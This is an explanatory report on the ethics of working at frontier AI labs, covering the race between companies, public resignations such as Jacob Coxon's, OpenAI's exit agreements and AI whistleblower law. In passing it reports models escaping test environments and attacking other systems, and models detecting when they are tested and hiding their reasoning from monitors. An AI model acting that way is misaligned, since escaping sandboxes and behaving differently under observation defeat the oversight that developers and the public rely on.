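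The difference may be smaller than it looks. Google, Meta and Anthropic have also disclosed that their models escaped test environments and attacked other systems. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, wrote in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that Anthropic had avoided an incident as severe as the Hugging Face attack partly through luck. He thinks competition pushes every frontier company to spend too little on safety. If he is right, competing makes the careful company less careful, and the 10% in the example starts to move towards 20%.

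Staying in the lead is also hard. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #192* that in October Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which took first place on a leading benchmark index only two weeks after the company's previous model. A company with a narrow lead can't pause for long to fix a safety problem without falling behind.

Somebody could also erase the lead by stealing the technology. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano argues that the labs should pause further progress on algorithms until they can secure their models and research secrets. Otherwise, he says, China could steal a superintelligence while it was still improving, and the American labs could no longer slow down even if they saw their own models going wrong. The worry is realistic, since Mowshowitz reports that friendly hackers testing security got into the Slack workspace where Anthropic does much of its work.

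The extra risk from a faster race is the hardest to judge. Anthropic's early delay in releasing Claude suggests that a careful company can join the race without immediately pushing others to hurry. But *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* points out that Anthropic later pitched investors on a model ten times more capable than the strongest at the time. Such plans give rivals a reason to speed up, though Google and OpenAI already had plenty.

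### Changing a company from inside

Shah told Wiblin that working out what safety research to do is easier than getting a company with competing demands to use it. If he is right, a good safety method may be useless without someone inside the company who understands its systems and can persuade the people who run them.

Staff have some bargaining power because they are hard to replace. The podcaster Wiblin argues in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that public pressure and objections from employees have achieved remarkably much for the effort involved. He thinks this is partly because many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and partly because managers fear losing talent if their staff decide that they are "the bad guys". But a manager has less to fear from an employee who will never leave, so people who stay to use their influence need to be willing to quit.

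Sometimes the managers don't listen. Frenkel and her colleagues describe two OpenAI employees who emailed top executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible to release the models on time. According to the workers, OpenAI added no security measures. Rosie Campbell, a policy researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, told Reuters that the company had become more siloed and that she found it harder to shape the technology's direction.

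Insiders may also fail to use the influence they have, for example because they always save it for a more important decision. Alex Turner resigned from Google DeepMind over its contract with the Pentagon. He says in Shapira's *Google DeepMind AI Safety Researcher Who Just RESIGNED Says P(Doom) is 25%* that people well known inside Google for caring about ethics "largely didn't act". These colleagues may have objected privately, or thought the contract acceptable.

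A board member has more power than a researcher who raises concerns by email, because directors can question executives and vote on who runs the company. Christiano, who once led alignment at OpenAI, joined its board and safety committee in September 2026. He wrote that if companies build superintelligence without more robust alignment, "I expect we will permanently lose control of it", according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). The chance of such a role is the strongest argument for working inside these companies, but very few worried researchers will ever be offered one.

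### Are the benefits worth the risk?

Amodei has put the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25%. He also wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) that AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten. Someone who believes both could reasonably want to build AI, especially if they or their parents have a disease with no cure yet.

This is a better reason to build powerful AI eventually than to build it quickly. About 62 million people die each year. Even if AI prevented every death from the day it arrived, a year's delay would mean about 62 million more deaths, or 0.76% of the 8.2 billion people now alive. Even if we count only people alive today, the delay would be worth it if it cut the risk of extinction by more than about three quarters of a percentage point. Someone who accepts Amodei's 25% estimate should find a reduction of that size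 easy to believe, if researchers would use the year well.

A patient can decide for herself whether to accept a dangerous operation, but a lab's employees would be deciding for everyone else as well. If they answer that their rivals haven't asked the public either, they are relying on the argument about careless competitors, not on the benefits.

### Complicity

Critics of working at AI companies say that a person who helps a company build something that might kill everyone is partly responsible for it, whatever her intentions. Under the test Thompson proposed for officials, she can be responsible without having trained a model herself. Fortune reported in 2024 that a commitment to safety was becoming a way for AI companies to attract talent. A respected safety researcher may therefore help her employer recruit people who make its models more capable, even if her own work never does.

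The usual reason given for staying is that quitting would let a researcher avoid complicity without making anyone safer. If everyone who worries about AI left, the companies would carry on with only the people who don't. This is a serious argument for someone like Nanda, whose job is to reduce the risk, but a much weaker one for a researcher whose job is to make models more capable. Coxon had that job, and told New York Magazine that at first it felt much like any other mathematical research, with the philosophy and strategy left to other people.

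An engineer who improves Claude's programming ability can justify her work on safety grounds only indirectly, by arguing that it helps a careful company lead. That argument depends on the three numbers that nobody has estimated. Many of the people who train frontier models are in the same position, as are those who sell them.

### Salary and shares

Money makes it harder to judge these arguments honestly. By 2024, some experienced AI researchers had reportedly received pay packages worth up to $10 million. Anthropic filed for a stock market listing in October 2026 and went public in what The Sunday Times called a record-breaking offering. Employees with shares had a strong financial incentive to believe staying was right.

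For effective altruists, the money can be a reason to stay, because they can give it away. Todd cites a cost of $3,000 to save a child's life, so a $10 million donation could save about 3,300 children. The blogger nescio13 (2026) reports in *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen’s Future* that the philosopher William MacAskill, one of the movement's founders, called the flotation "a huge unlock of charitable money". The blogger wonders if the donations are like "winning a hand of Whist on the Titanic", and complains that MacAskill's interviewer never asked whether the movement had also helped to bring about the danger.

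Planning to donate the shares doesn't remove the bias, because someone who wants to save 3,300 children has a strong reason to hope the price goes up. But an employee who warns people about her own company's products is arguing against her financial interest, which makes her warning more credible. How much more credible depends on whether such warnings hurt the share price. People still bought Anthropic's shares after Reuters reported in September that the company planned to tell investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

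Phuong's advice to be suspicious is sensible, but it doesn't help an employee decide whether to trust herself. She could write down in advance what would make her leave, such as the company releasing a model that its safety team had rejected, and give the list to a friend who owns no shares in the company. Nanda's condition, that his work must directly reduce the risk, is a good start, but he has to judge for himself whether he still meets it.

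### Safety work that sells products

A safety researcher can speed up AI by accident. While working on alignment at OpenAI, Christiano helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings. The method later helped make ChatGPT possible. *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* argues that this is a general pattern. Methods for inspecting and aligning models can help companies build more useful products, and researchers who describe a dangerous ability may give others the idea of building it.

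Christiano has defended his work by arguing that it sped up AI only modestly and that researchers needed this simple method before they could study harder problems. Others would probably have found it soon anyway. Companies are also more willing to pay for safety research that improves their products. To avoid speeding up AI, the best work is probably research with little use in a product, such as finding out whether a model hides its reasoning, but a company under pressure is likely to cut that research first.

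### Could one company simply stop?

Irving thinks the companies exaggerate how much they need one another's agreement to slow down, and that a company could stop on its own. "If you're doing a very dangerous thing, you should just slow down," he told Reuters. He said their version of pacing is "don't speed up a lot".

Karnofsky, who now works at Anthropic, disagrees. He thinks too many people in AI don't believe in the risks or don't want to slow down. If Anthropic dropped out, he expects its rivals would be delighted, because they would have a better chance of winning and could hire the people who want to work at the frontier. He argues that a frontier company can do more good by developing cheap, practical safety measures that others might adopt.

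Karnofsky's objection is stronger against dropping out for good than against a short delay. In the example above, a careful company that left would remove the three points of risk it had added by racing, but would also lose the three-point reduction it achieved by making a careful leader more likely. But a company six months ahead could delay for three months to work on safety and still lead, and one level with its rivals could at least hold back its most dangerous model. Without waiting for Anthropic or Google to agree, OpenAI did this in September 2026, when it withheld a model more powerful than the ones it was selling.

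## Why do some resign and warn the public?

Coxon and Hubinger both think AI could kill everyone, and neither knows of a plan for controlling a superintelligence. Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 while Hubinger stayed, so fear of extinction can't by itself explain why people resign. Researchers who have left frontier labs with a public warning since 2023 had varied complaints, including neglected safety work, advertising and military contracts.

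| Who left | Job | Main stated reason | Evidence offered | What came next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton, May 2023 | Senior researcher, Google | To speak freely about the dangers of AI | Public arguments about how neural networks learn | Lectures and interviews |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, April 2024 | Governance researcher, OpenAI | Lost trust in how OpenAI would handle AGI | A product test that skipped a safety review | Founded a forecasting group |
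| Jan Leike, May 2024 | Co-head of the superalignment team, OpenAI | Neglected safety work | His team's shortage of computing power | Similar work at Anthropic |
| Miles Brundage, October 2024 | Senior adviser on AGI readiness, OpenAI | Independence and freedom to publish | His own judgment that no lab was ready | Founded a nonprofit that promotes outside audits |
| Steven Adler, November 2024 | Safety researcher, OpenAI | The danger of the race | The lack of any solution to alignment | Independent writing |
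| Mrinank Sharma, February 2026 | Head of safeguards research, Anthropic | A conflict between values and conduct | General experience, with no specific incident | Writing and studying poetry |
| Zoë Hitzig, February 2026 | Researcher, OpenAI | Advertising in ChatGPT | OpenAI's advertising plans | Argued for other ways to fund chatbots |
| Alex Turner, 2026 | Safety researcher, Google DeepMind | A Pentagon contract | The contract and his colleagues' inaction | Criticised that inaction in an interview |
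| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | Pretraining researcher, Anthropic | The race to superintelligence | Colleagues' private fears and recent AI break-ins | Left the industry |

### What they objected to

Hinton had the smallest quarrel with his employer. At 75, he told the New York Times that he wanted to discuss the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. His view of the technology had changed. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, recalls that Hinton had expected general AI to take decades and then shortened his estimate, and gives Hinton's odds of a catastrophe as 10% to 20%. One of Hinton's arguments, which didn't depend on any of Google's secrets, was that many copies of a digital model can each learn something different and share it all, which human brains can't do. People listened because he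 had helped to invent the methods behind modern AI.

Leike, by contrast, complained about one company. He wrote that at OpenAI "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". In 2023 OpenAI had promised his team, which was meant to find a way to control superintelligence, a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Leike said the team had struggled to get enough for its research, which only an insider could have known. Because his complaint was about OpenAI alone, he could leave in protest and take up much the same work at a competitor.

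Kokotajlo had resigned a month earlier because he no longer trusted OpenAI to behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He also told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in its search engine in India without waiting for approval from a safety board it shared with OpenAI. Microsoft first denied this and then confirmed it. Kokotajlo later founded the AI Futures Project, which publishes detailed forecasts of how AI might develop.

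Brundage, who had reviewed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* nine years earlier, left on friendlier terms. He wanted to publish with fewer restrictions and be less biased, and he thought that neither OpenAI nor any other lab was ready for AGI. In January 2025, two months after leaving, Adler wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of development. He argued that even a lab that wants to be careful will speed up if a rival cuts corners. Coxon made nearly the same argument 20 months later, to a much larger audience.

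Two researchers resigned in the same week of February 2026 for other reasons. Sharma told his colleagues at Anthropic that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Briefly's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. He thought the world was in peril from a series of connected crises, of which AI was only one. He didn't name a decision Anthropic had got wrong, so outsiders couldn't tell how serious the pressures he mentioned were.

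Hitzig's complaint was more specific. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, relationships and beliefs about God, and she feared that advertising built on those conversations could manipulate users in ways nobody knows how to detect or prevent. BBC News reports that she suspected OpenAI might already be eroding its own principles to keep people using ChatGPT. She worried that a company with advertising income would find manipulation harder and harder to resist, though she didn't claim to have seen any.

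Hitzig's argument doesn't depend on superintelligence being possible. Turner fears a catastrophe and puts the chance at 25%, but he worked at Google DeepMind despite that fear and left over a military contract. Listing all nine people as proof that insiders expect extinction therefore misrepresents several of them. They are better evidence that people who joined these companies to do good have come to distrust them on many subjects.

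### Coxon before his resignation

Coxon didn't fit the usual picture of a worried safety researcher. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he read *Superintelligence* at school, won two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad and studied mathematics at Cambridge. He spent time among rationalists in London who wanted to reform the British government, and tried energy trading before OpenAI took him on in 2023 through a programme for researchers new to AI. A former OpenAI colleague called him a "normal researcher", and he wasn't known for strong views on safety.

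Coxon worked at both companies on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, in which it learns from huge amounts of text, images and code before later stages train it to behave in particular ways. His work made models more capable. A friend once tried to persuade him to give it up because it could be dangerous for the world, but he continued. He noticed when safety researchers such as Kokotajlo left OpenAI, but he assumed that governments would coordinate a slowdown if one became necessary.

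Around May 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. He found the company's efforts sincere, according to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his Wall Street Journal interview. But he came to believe that no company can responsibly build AI more capable than people without government intervention or a coordinated industry slowdown. He thought the world was on course for some of the most aggressive scenarios, in which things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

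He had been at Anthropic for only four months. In an interview in *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), he said he reached his breaking point because models were becoming harder to monitor just as the pressure to win was growing. For instance, he said that models' ability to detect when someone is testing them had gone from science fiction to "just a daily fact of working with these AIs".

### What he accused the companies of

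On 8 September 2026, Coxon announced his resignation in a series of posts on X and said he was leaving the industry. "Neither company is acting responsibly," he wrote of OpenAI and Anthropic. He said that many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", and that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were trying to get to superintelligence first because they believed nobody else would act responsibly.

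Coxon's charge against OpenAI is hard to test because it is about what people there take seriously. It can't apply to everyone, since days earlier Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had called for "extreme caution" and written that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer (Financial Express, 2026). Coxon's description may still be fair, because he said only "many", and because OpenAI executives had continued tests after two employees warned them about poor monitoring.

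Coxon's objection to Anthropic was an attack on the argument that the race needs a careful leader. He called entering the last stage of the race "a hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". He thought anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should first be extraordinarily confident that there is no better path. He told Mills that "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people justify pushing ahead. His criticism targets the weakest point in the case for staying in the race, since a company that overestimates how reckless its rivals are will also overestimate the good it does by beating them.

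However, Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead. He also told WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI (Gonzales, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher Quits*). These remarks seem to conflict with "neither company is acting responsibly" unless he thinks no company in a race can act responsibly, which does seem to be his view. But someone who saw only the first post could easily think he had witnessed misconduct.

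Coxon doesn't call himself a whistleblower, because he didn't reveal any company secrets. He says he only repeated in public what researchers tell each other in private. His most important testimony was that he had heard many executives and senior researchers express fear in private, though they choose sensible-sounding words for the press. He didn't name them, so on the first day readers had to take his word for it.

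He left two months before his first Anthropic shares would have vested, so it is hard to claim he was promoting the company. He still holds shares in OpenAI, and a slowdown would probably reduce their value.

### His appeal to colleagues

Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, which gives the thread in Turkish, includes Coxon's views on coordination, which most English reports left out. He was hopeful, and thought warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made it more feasible for American labs to agree on a pace. But he didn't think the world was on course to prevent a global race, and said preventing one might require sacrifices such as a temporary ban on making models more capable. In his interview with WIRED, he suggested that OpenAI and Anthropic could start by agreeing on limits to recursive self-improvement.

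He ended by asking researchers at the labs to imagine what the next few years would feel like, and to consider whether they wanted to start training a superintelligence "without a rigorous understanding of its mind" (quoted in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*). He said they could keep their heads down and tell themselves it was happening anyway, or they could use "this moment to call for different conditions" (quoted in The National).

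Coxon didn't ask his colleagues to resign. They could call for different conditions more effectively as employees, since a company has more reason to negotiate with people it still needs. His own resignation may have been the best way to get their attention, but if everyone who agreed with him had also resigned, nobody would have been left inside the company to make the demand.

### Two colleagues agree

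Hubinger agreed with Coxon within hours and gave his own estimate of more than 10% within a decade. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. In a later post, he said that the risk from present models was low but that he worried about recursive self-improvement, which Anthropic had said was happening faster than it expected.

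Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote a longer reply in a personal capacity. He said that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction or something similarly bad, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He wrote that they continue building it partly for commercial reasons and partly because they think less responsible developers would otherwise win.

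Marks also said that current methods can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but can't robustly align them. He described the closest thing to a plan, which is to hope that these systems become good enough at alignment work to align their successors better than people can align today's models. But people would be trusting this work to systems they haven't managed to align. Marks stays because he hopes his safety research will make extinction less likely.

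Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, notes that several researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but that this time current employees publicly confirmed some of what the departing researcher said. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, wrote in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that he found their replies more shocking than the resignation. He remembered hearing in 2023 about one former OpenAI engineer who was sure that runaway self-improvement was only months away.

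The confirmation matters because people who leave and people who stay have opposite reasons to misstate the danger. Someone who has just given up a good job may exaggerate it to justify leaving, and an employer can easily dismiss him as disgruntled. Someone who still has the job has good reasons to play it down, since he has to explain to himself and others why he is helping to build the technology. When both give the same account of what people at Anthropic believe, it is probably true, at least of the people they know.

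But they agreed about less than many headlines suggested. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, call the warnings vague and "impossible to validate or appraise". Hubinger and Marks confirmed that their colleagues are afraid but didn't show that the fear is justified. Hubinger also didn't accept that Anthropic is acting irresponsibly. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), Hubinger considered the argument about less careful rivals a good enough reason to keep working at Anthropic, but Coxon did not.

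A third supporter, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Lichtenberg counts him among Anthropic's staff, but Benton had left for METR in late August. As a teenager, he had been on the same British mathematics team as Coxon, so he wasn't a completely independent witness.

Marks's remark about seniority may be the most important claim in either reply. If the people who know most are the most frightened, outsiders should probably be more frightened too. But he gave no figures, and there is another possible explanation. Anthropic's most senior people include founders who started the company because they were already worried, so they may always have been more concerned than later recruits. He also wrote that many staff "desperately want to slow down", and that this was the purpose of the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. He signed it, but some other signatories didn't think the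 current pace was dangerous yet.

### Why this warning travelled further

Coxon's announcement had more than 100 million views within days. Leike's in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Sharma's had about one million in its first two days. These figures count the same person again each time a post appears on their screen, but Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*, reported Coxon's views as "more than 100 million people".

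Lichtenberg considers Leike's post nearly identical to Coxon's, so he looks to the audience to explain the different responses. By September 2026 most Americans opposed having a data centre near their home, and 77% in one poll worried about higher electricity rates. In his account, people who already resented the industry were more receptive to the warning that it might kill them. He also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible each time people hear it, regardless of the evidence. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so Coxon's enormous audience is not evidence for or against his claim.

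The posts differed more than Lichtenberg thinks. Leike accused one company of neglecting safety, whereas Coxon said that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by 2030, a much more frightening claim. Circumstances had also changed. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, mentions the attack on Hugging Face and OpenAI's mathematical results, which had made the power of AI seem more real to people outside the field.

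Coxon also had help. He gave the Wall Street Journal an exclusive before he posted, and AI safety groups quickly spread his message. Lambert suspects that Coxon asked some of them for help that morning, but considers this normal and doesn't think anyone expected such a response. Coxon says he decided to leave on his own and only then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. His reasons for resigning could be sincere even if he planned how to announce it.

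### Leaving and speaking up

The economist Albert Hirschman gave the standard account of this kind of choice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its members can leave (exit) or stay and try to change it (voice). Loyalty makes them put off leaving, which gives them more time to try to change it. He noticed that exit can weaken voice, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave. For example, if the most demanding parents take their children out of a failing state school, the school loses the parents who would have complained the loudest.

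A lab can lose its best critics when they resign. The researchers who left OpenAI in 2024 were probably among those most likely to object to its next rushed release. Resignations make news, so it is easy to overlook the objections these researchers might have raised if they had stayed.

Resigning publicly makes a person's warning more credible, since most people don't give up a well-paid job to make a point they don't believe. It also lets them speak without considering an employer. Staff who give interviews while still employed often leave out their bluntest opinions, and listeners may conclude that they are calmer than they are. Hubinger and Marks were unusually frank for people who still had jobs to lose. How frank other employees can safely be depends on their contracts and managers.

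A person who resigns gives up information and influence. Coxon could describe Anthropic as it was in early September, but he can't see how the next model behaves in tests. Within a year or two, a former employee knows little more than a well-informed outsider, unless friends inside keep sharing information. Hubinger, who stayed, can still argue with the people who decide how to train Claude. Coxon's resignation made people listen, but he can't repeat that protest.

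What people give up by leaving depends heavily on their job. Coxon worked on capabilities and had little say over safety, so he gave up much less influence over the danger than Hubinger would. Leike's position formally gave him more influence to lose, but by his own account he had already been losing the argument inside OpenAI. Hinton was already famous and near the end of his career, so he did not need Google to be heard.

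Hirschman also saw that people who leave an organisation can't always escape the harm it does. A manager who resigns from a factory because it pollutes the air still has to breathe that air. In such cases, he thought, people may convince themselves they must stay to prevent the worst, and this conviction grows stronger as the organisation becomes more dangerous, so they find it hardest to leave when they have the most reason to. His examples included American officials who privately opposed the Vietnam War and stayed to argue against it. President Johnson reportedly greeted one doubting aide as "Mr. Stop-the-Bombing". Colleagues came to expect the officials' objections and stopped taking them seriously.

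A safety researcher who objects before every release has a good case for staying if her objections delay a launch or change how the company tests a model. If managers listen politely but never change anything, she is mostly helping them feel that they have considered the risks. Leaving doesn't guarantee a better result, though. Rotblat's departure did not delay the atomic bomb, and a lab can replace one pretraining researcher fairly easily.

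### The people nobody counts

News stories about an "exodus" of safety researchers usually list the people who left with a warning, which gives a misleading picture of the others who left and of those who stayed. People also leave to start companies, earn more, work with friends, study, rest or move home. Financial Express describes a seemingly endless streak of staff changes as Anthropic and OpenAI prepared to go public. Going public gives employees a financial reason to leave once they own their shares.

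The venture capital firm SignalFire estimated in 2025 that 80% of Anthropic's employees were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind and 67% at OpenAI. If people leave at a steady rate, about 11% of Anthropic's staff and 18% of OpenAI's go each year. Glass.ai counted 373 safety staff at four labs, so at those rates between about 40 and 70 would leave in a typical year, even if none had become more worried. News reports that list departures without giving team sizes could therefore make ordinary turnover look like an exodus. However, these rates cover all employees, and safety staff may leave at different rates.

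Kokotajlo told Fortune in August 2024 that OpenAI had once had about 30 people working on AGI safety and that only about 16 remained. At the company's usual turnover rate, five or six of the 30 would have left in a year, so a loss of about 14 is hard to explain as ordinary turnover. However, the count is Kokotajlo's own and depends on whom he considered a safety researcher. He thought people had given up individually, without coordinating.

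Even then, their reasons differed. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, moved to Anthropic that August to concentrate on alignment, but he said explicitly that a lack of support for such work at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Lichtenberg lists Sutskever's departure in May 2024 among the safety-motivated ones, and Sutskever later founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. But when he left, he wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI. He may have been more worried than he let on, but counting his departure as a public warning requires guessing at his motives.

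The list of public resignations can't show whether most lab employees share Coxon's views, because it leaves out people who quit quietly and people who stay. Some who quit quietly found a better job, while others may be as frightened as Coxon but dislike publicity or fear the consequences of speaking. Staff who are content with their employer's safety work rarely make the news, and neither do most new arrivals, though Karnofsky and Carlsmith both joined Anthropic after years of working on AI risk elsewhere. Lambert believes that a substantial group of lab employees share Coxon's views, but he isn't sure whether they are a majority.

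Low turnover isn't reassuring either. Anthropic kept more of its staff than the other labs in SignalFire's comparison, and those who have stayed include Hubinger and Marks.

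## What makes it hard for employees to speak?

Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose shares they had already earned unless they promised never to criticise the company. OpenAI has since dropped that demand. But an employee of a frontier lab who speaks about her concerns may still risk her job, her visa and a lot of money, and the law protects her only in some circumstances.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

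Lab employees receive much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that vests, or becomes theirs, over time. Most of them regard vested equity as money they have already earned. In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI could take it back. She described an exit agreement that forbade former employees from ever criticising the company, or even admitting that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which was probably worth millions of dollars.

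Lawyers call such a ban a non-disparagement clause. It goes further than a confidentiality clause, which protects secrets, because it also covers opinions based on public information. Hiding the agreement made it more effective, since outsiders couldn't tell whether a former employee had no complaints or had agreed not to voice them. Gizmodo reported that some staff had only a week to decide whether to sign.

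Kokotajlo refused to sign when he left in April 2024. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. He has said it was about 85% of his family's net worth.

The day after Piper's story, Altman said that OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he hadn't known about it, according to Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements*. He called it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai", in a post that Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces. Vox then obtained company documents containing the equity provisions, some of which reportedly carried Altman's signature. The signature shows that the terms reached him, but it doesn't prove that he knew about them, because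 executives sign many papers they haven't read closely.

On 23 May OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested equity and would not, whether or not they had signed. Kokotajlo therefore kept his equity. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was releasing most former employees from their promises not to disparage it; the exceptions were those whose agreements also stopped OpenAI from criticising them. A company statement quoted in *openai fallout*, a LessWrong post, said that OpenAI would remove the clause from its standard exit papers. OpenAI's point that it never enforced the clause is a weak defence, because it had no reason to enforce it against people who stayed quiet.

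Other clauses may have discouraged staff from going to the government. In July 2024 The Washington Post reported that whistleblowers had filed a complaint with the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. They said OpenAI's agreements had required staff to get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities, and to waive any reward for doing so. OpenAI replied that its policy protected employees' right to make such reports.

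Anthropic had a milder version of the same problem. That July it acknowledged that some of its severance agreements had included non-disparagement clauses and said it wouldn't enforce them against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

### "A Right to Warn"

Kokotajlo and 12 others published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* on 4 June 2024, less than two weeks after OpenAI's reversal. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

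1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by interfering with vested equity.
2. Current and former staff can raise concerns anonymously with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. The company will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. The company will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

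Eleven of the letter's 13 signers had worked at OpenAI and two at Google DeepMind. Six withheld their names, including all four who still worked at OpenAI. Nanda, at Google DeepMind, was the only current lab employee who signed openly. Bengio, Hinton and Russell endorsed the letter.

The last principle is the most demanding for a company, which would have to tolerate some leaks. The signers limited it by agreeing that staff should use an anonymous process first, once an adequate one exists. Until then, they wanted staff to be free to go to the public.

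No frontier lab seems to have adopted all four. OpenAI and Anthropic have mostly met the first by giving up non-disparagement clauses. On the second, OpenAI set up an anonymous hotline and published its policy on raising concerns in October 2024. The Future of Life Institute found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only leading lab to have published its whistleblowing policy in full. But the signers wanted much more than a company hotline, which need not pass concerns to a regulator or an independent organisation. Hubinger and Marks openly agreed with Coxon in 2026, which suggests that Anthropic tolerates a good deal of public criticism, but it could withdraw that tolerance more easily than a written commitment.

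Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said that readers hoping for startling revelations would be disappointed. Kokotajlo's one specific complaint in the press at the time was about Microsoft's early test of GPT-4 in its search engine. Platformer suggested that the charges might be thin because agreements stopped the signers from saying more. This is plausible, but people with nothing more to say would be just as silent, so the signers' silence can't count as evidence of hidden misconduct.

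### Dangers that break no law

Most American employees work "at will", so their employers can dismiss them for any reason the law doesn't forbid. Whistleblower laws protect people who report certain kinds of wrongdoing, usually illegal acts. An engineer who reports that her company faked an emissions test can rely on such a law, but an evaluator who reports that a new model hides its reasoning may not be able to, because building and selling that model may be legal.

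Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 gave its staff one more protection. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protects employees of listed companies who report what they reasonably believe is fraud against shareholders. If Anthropic told investors that a model had passed a safety test when it had failed, an employee could report that. But describing a frightening product accurately isn't fraud, and Anthropic planned to warn investors about existential risk, so an employee would find it hard to argue that the company had hidden the general danger.

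Lawmakers have begun to write rules for AI staff in particular. The table compares the main ones.

| Law | Who it covers | What they may report | To whom | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of SB 53 | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with authority to investigate | A lawsuit, court orders against retaliation, and legal fees |
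| US AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still a bill | Current and former employees and contractors of AI companies | Security vulnerabilities, breaches of federal law, or a failure to respond to a specific danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress or a supervisor | A complaint to the Labor Department, then a lawsuit for reinstatement, back pay and damages |
| EU AI Act and Whistleblower Directive, together since August 2026 | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff who learned of a breach through work | Breaches of the AI Act | The employer, national authorities or the EU's AI Office, and the public in limited cases | National remedies, including compensation and temporary court orders |

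SB 53 partly closes the gap that the 2024 signers complained about, because a covered employee can report a serious danger even if nobody has broken a law. But the danger must be a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. This includes incidents in which a model escapes its developer's control. SB 53 also requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a covered employee can report her company for violating that framework.

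The law is weak because it covers few people. Hubinger, who leads alignment science, is very probably covered. Coxon probably wasn't, since his job was to make models more capable. An engineer who happens to notice that nobody is monitoring a dangerous test may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which requires reasonable cause to believe that someone has broken a law or regulation.

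The federal bill would cover far more people. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), the bill would protect anyone in the covered group who reasonably believes they are reporting a vulnerability or violation, even if they turn out to be wrong. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with bipartisan support. In late September 2026 he tried to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block, and it was still pending on 5 November.

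Congress has found it easier to protect people who report something plainly illegal. Mangalorean's *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes a bill that would protect people who report illegal exports of AI chips from retaliation and give them 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. The Senate passed it in 2026, but it still needed House approval. The bill would cover an employee who reports that her lab is shipping chips to China, but not one who reports that the lab can't control its newest model.

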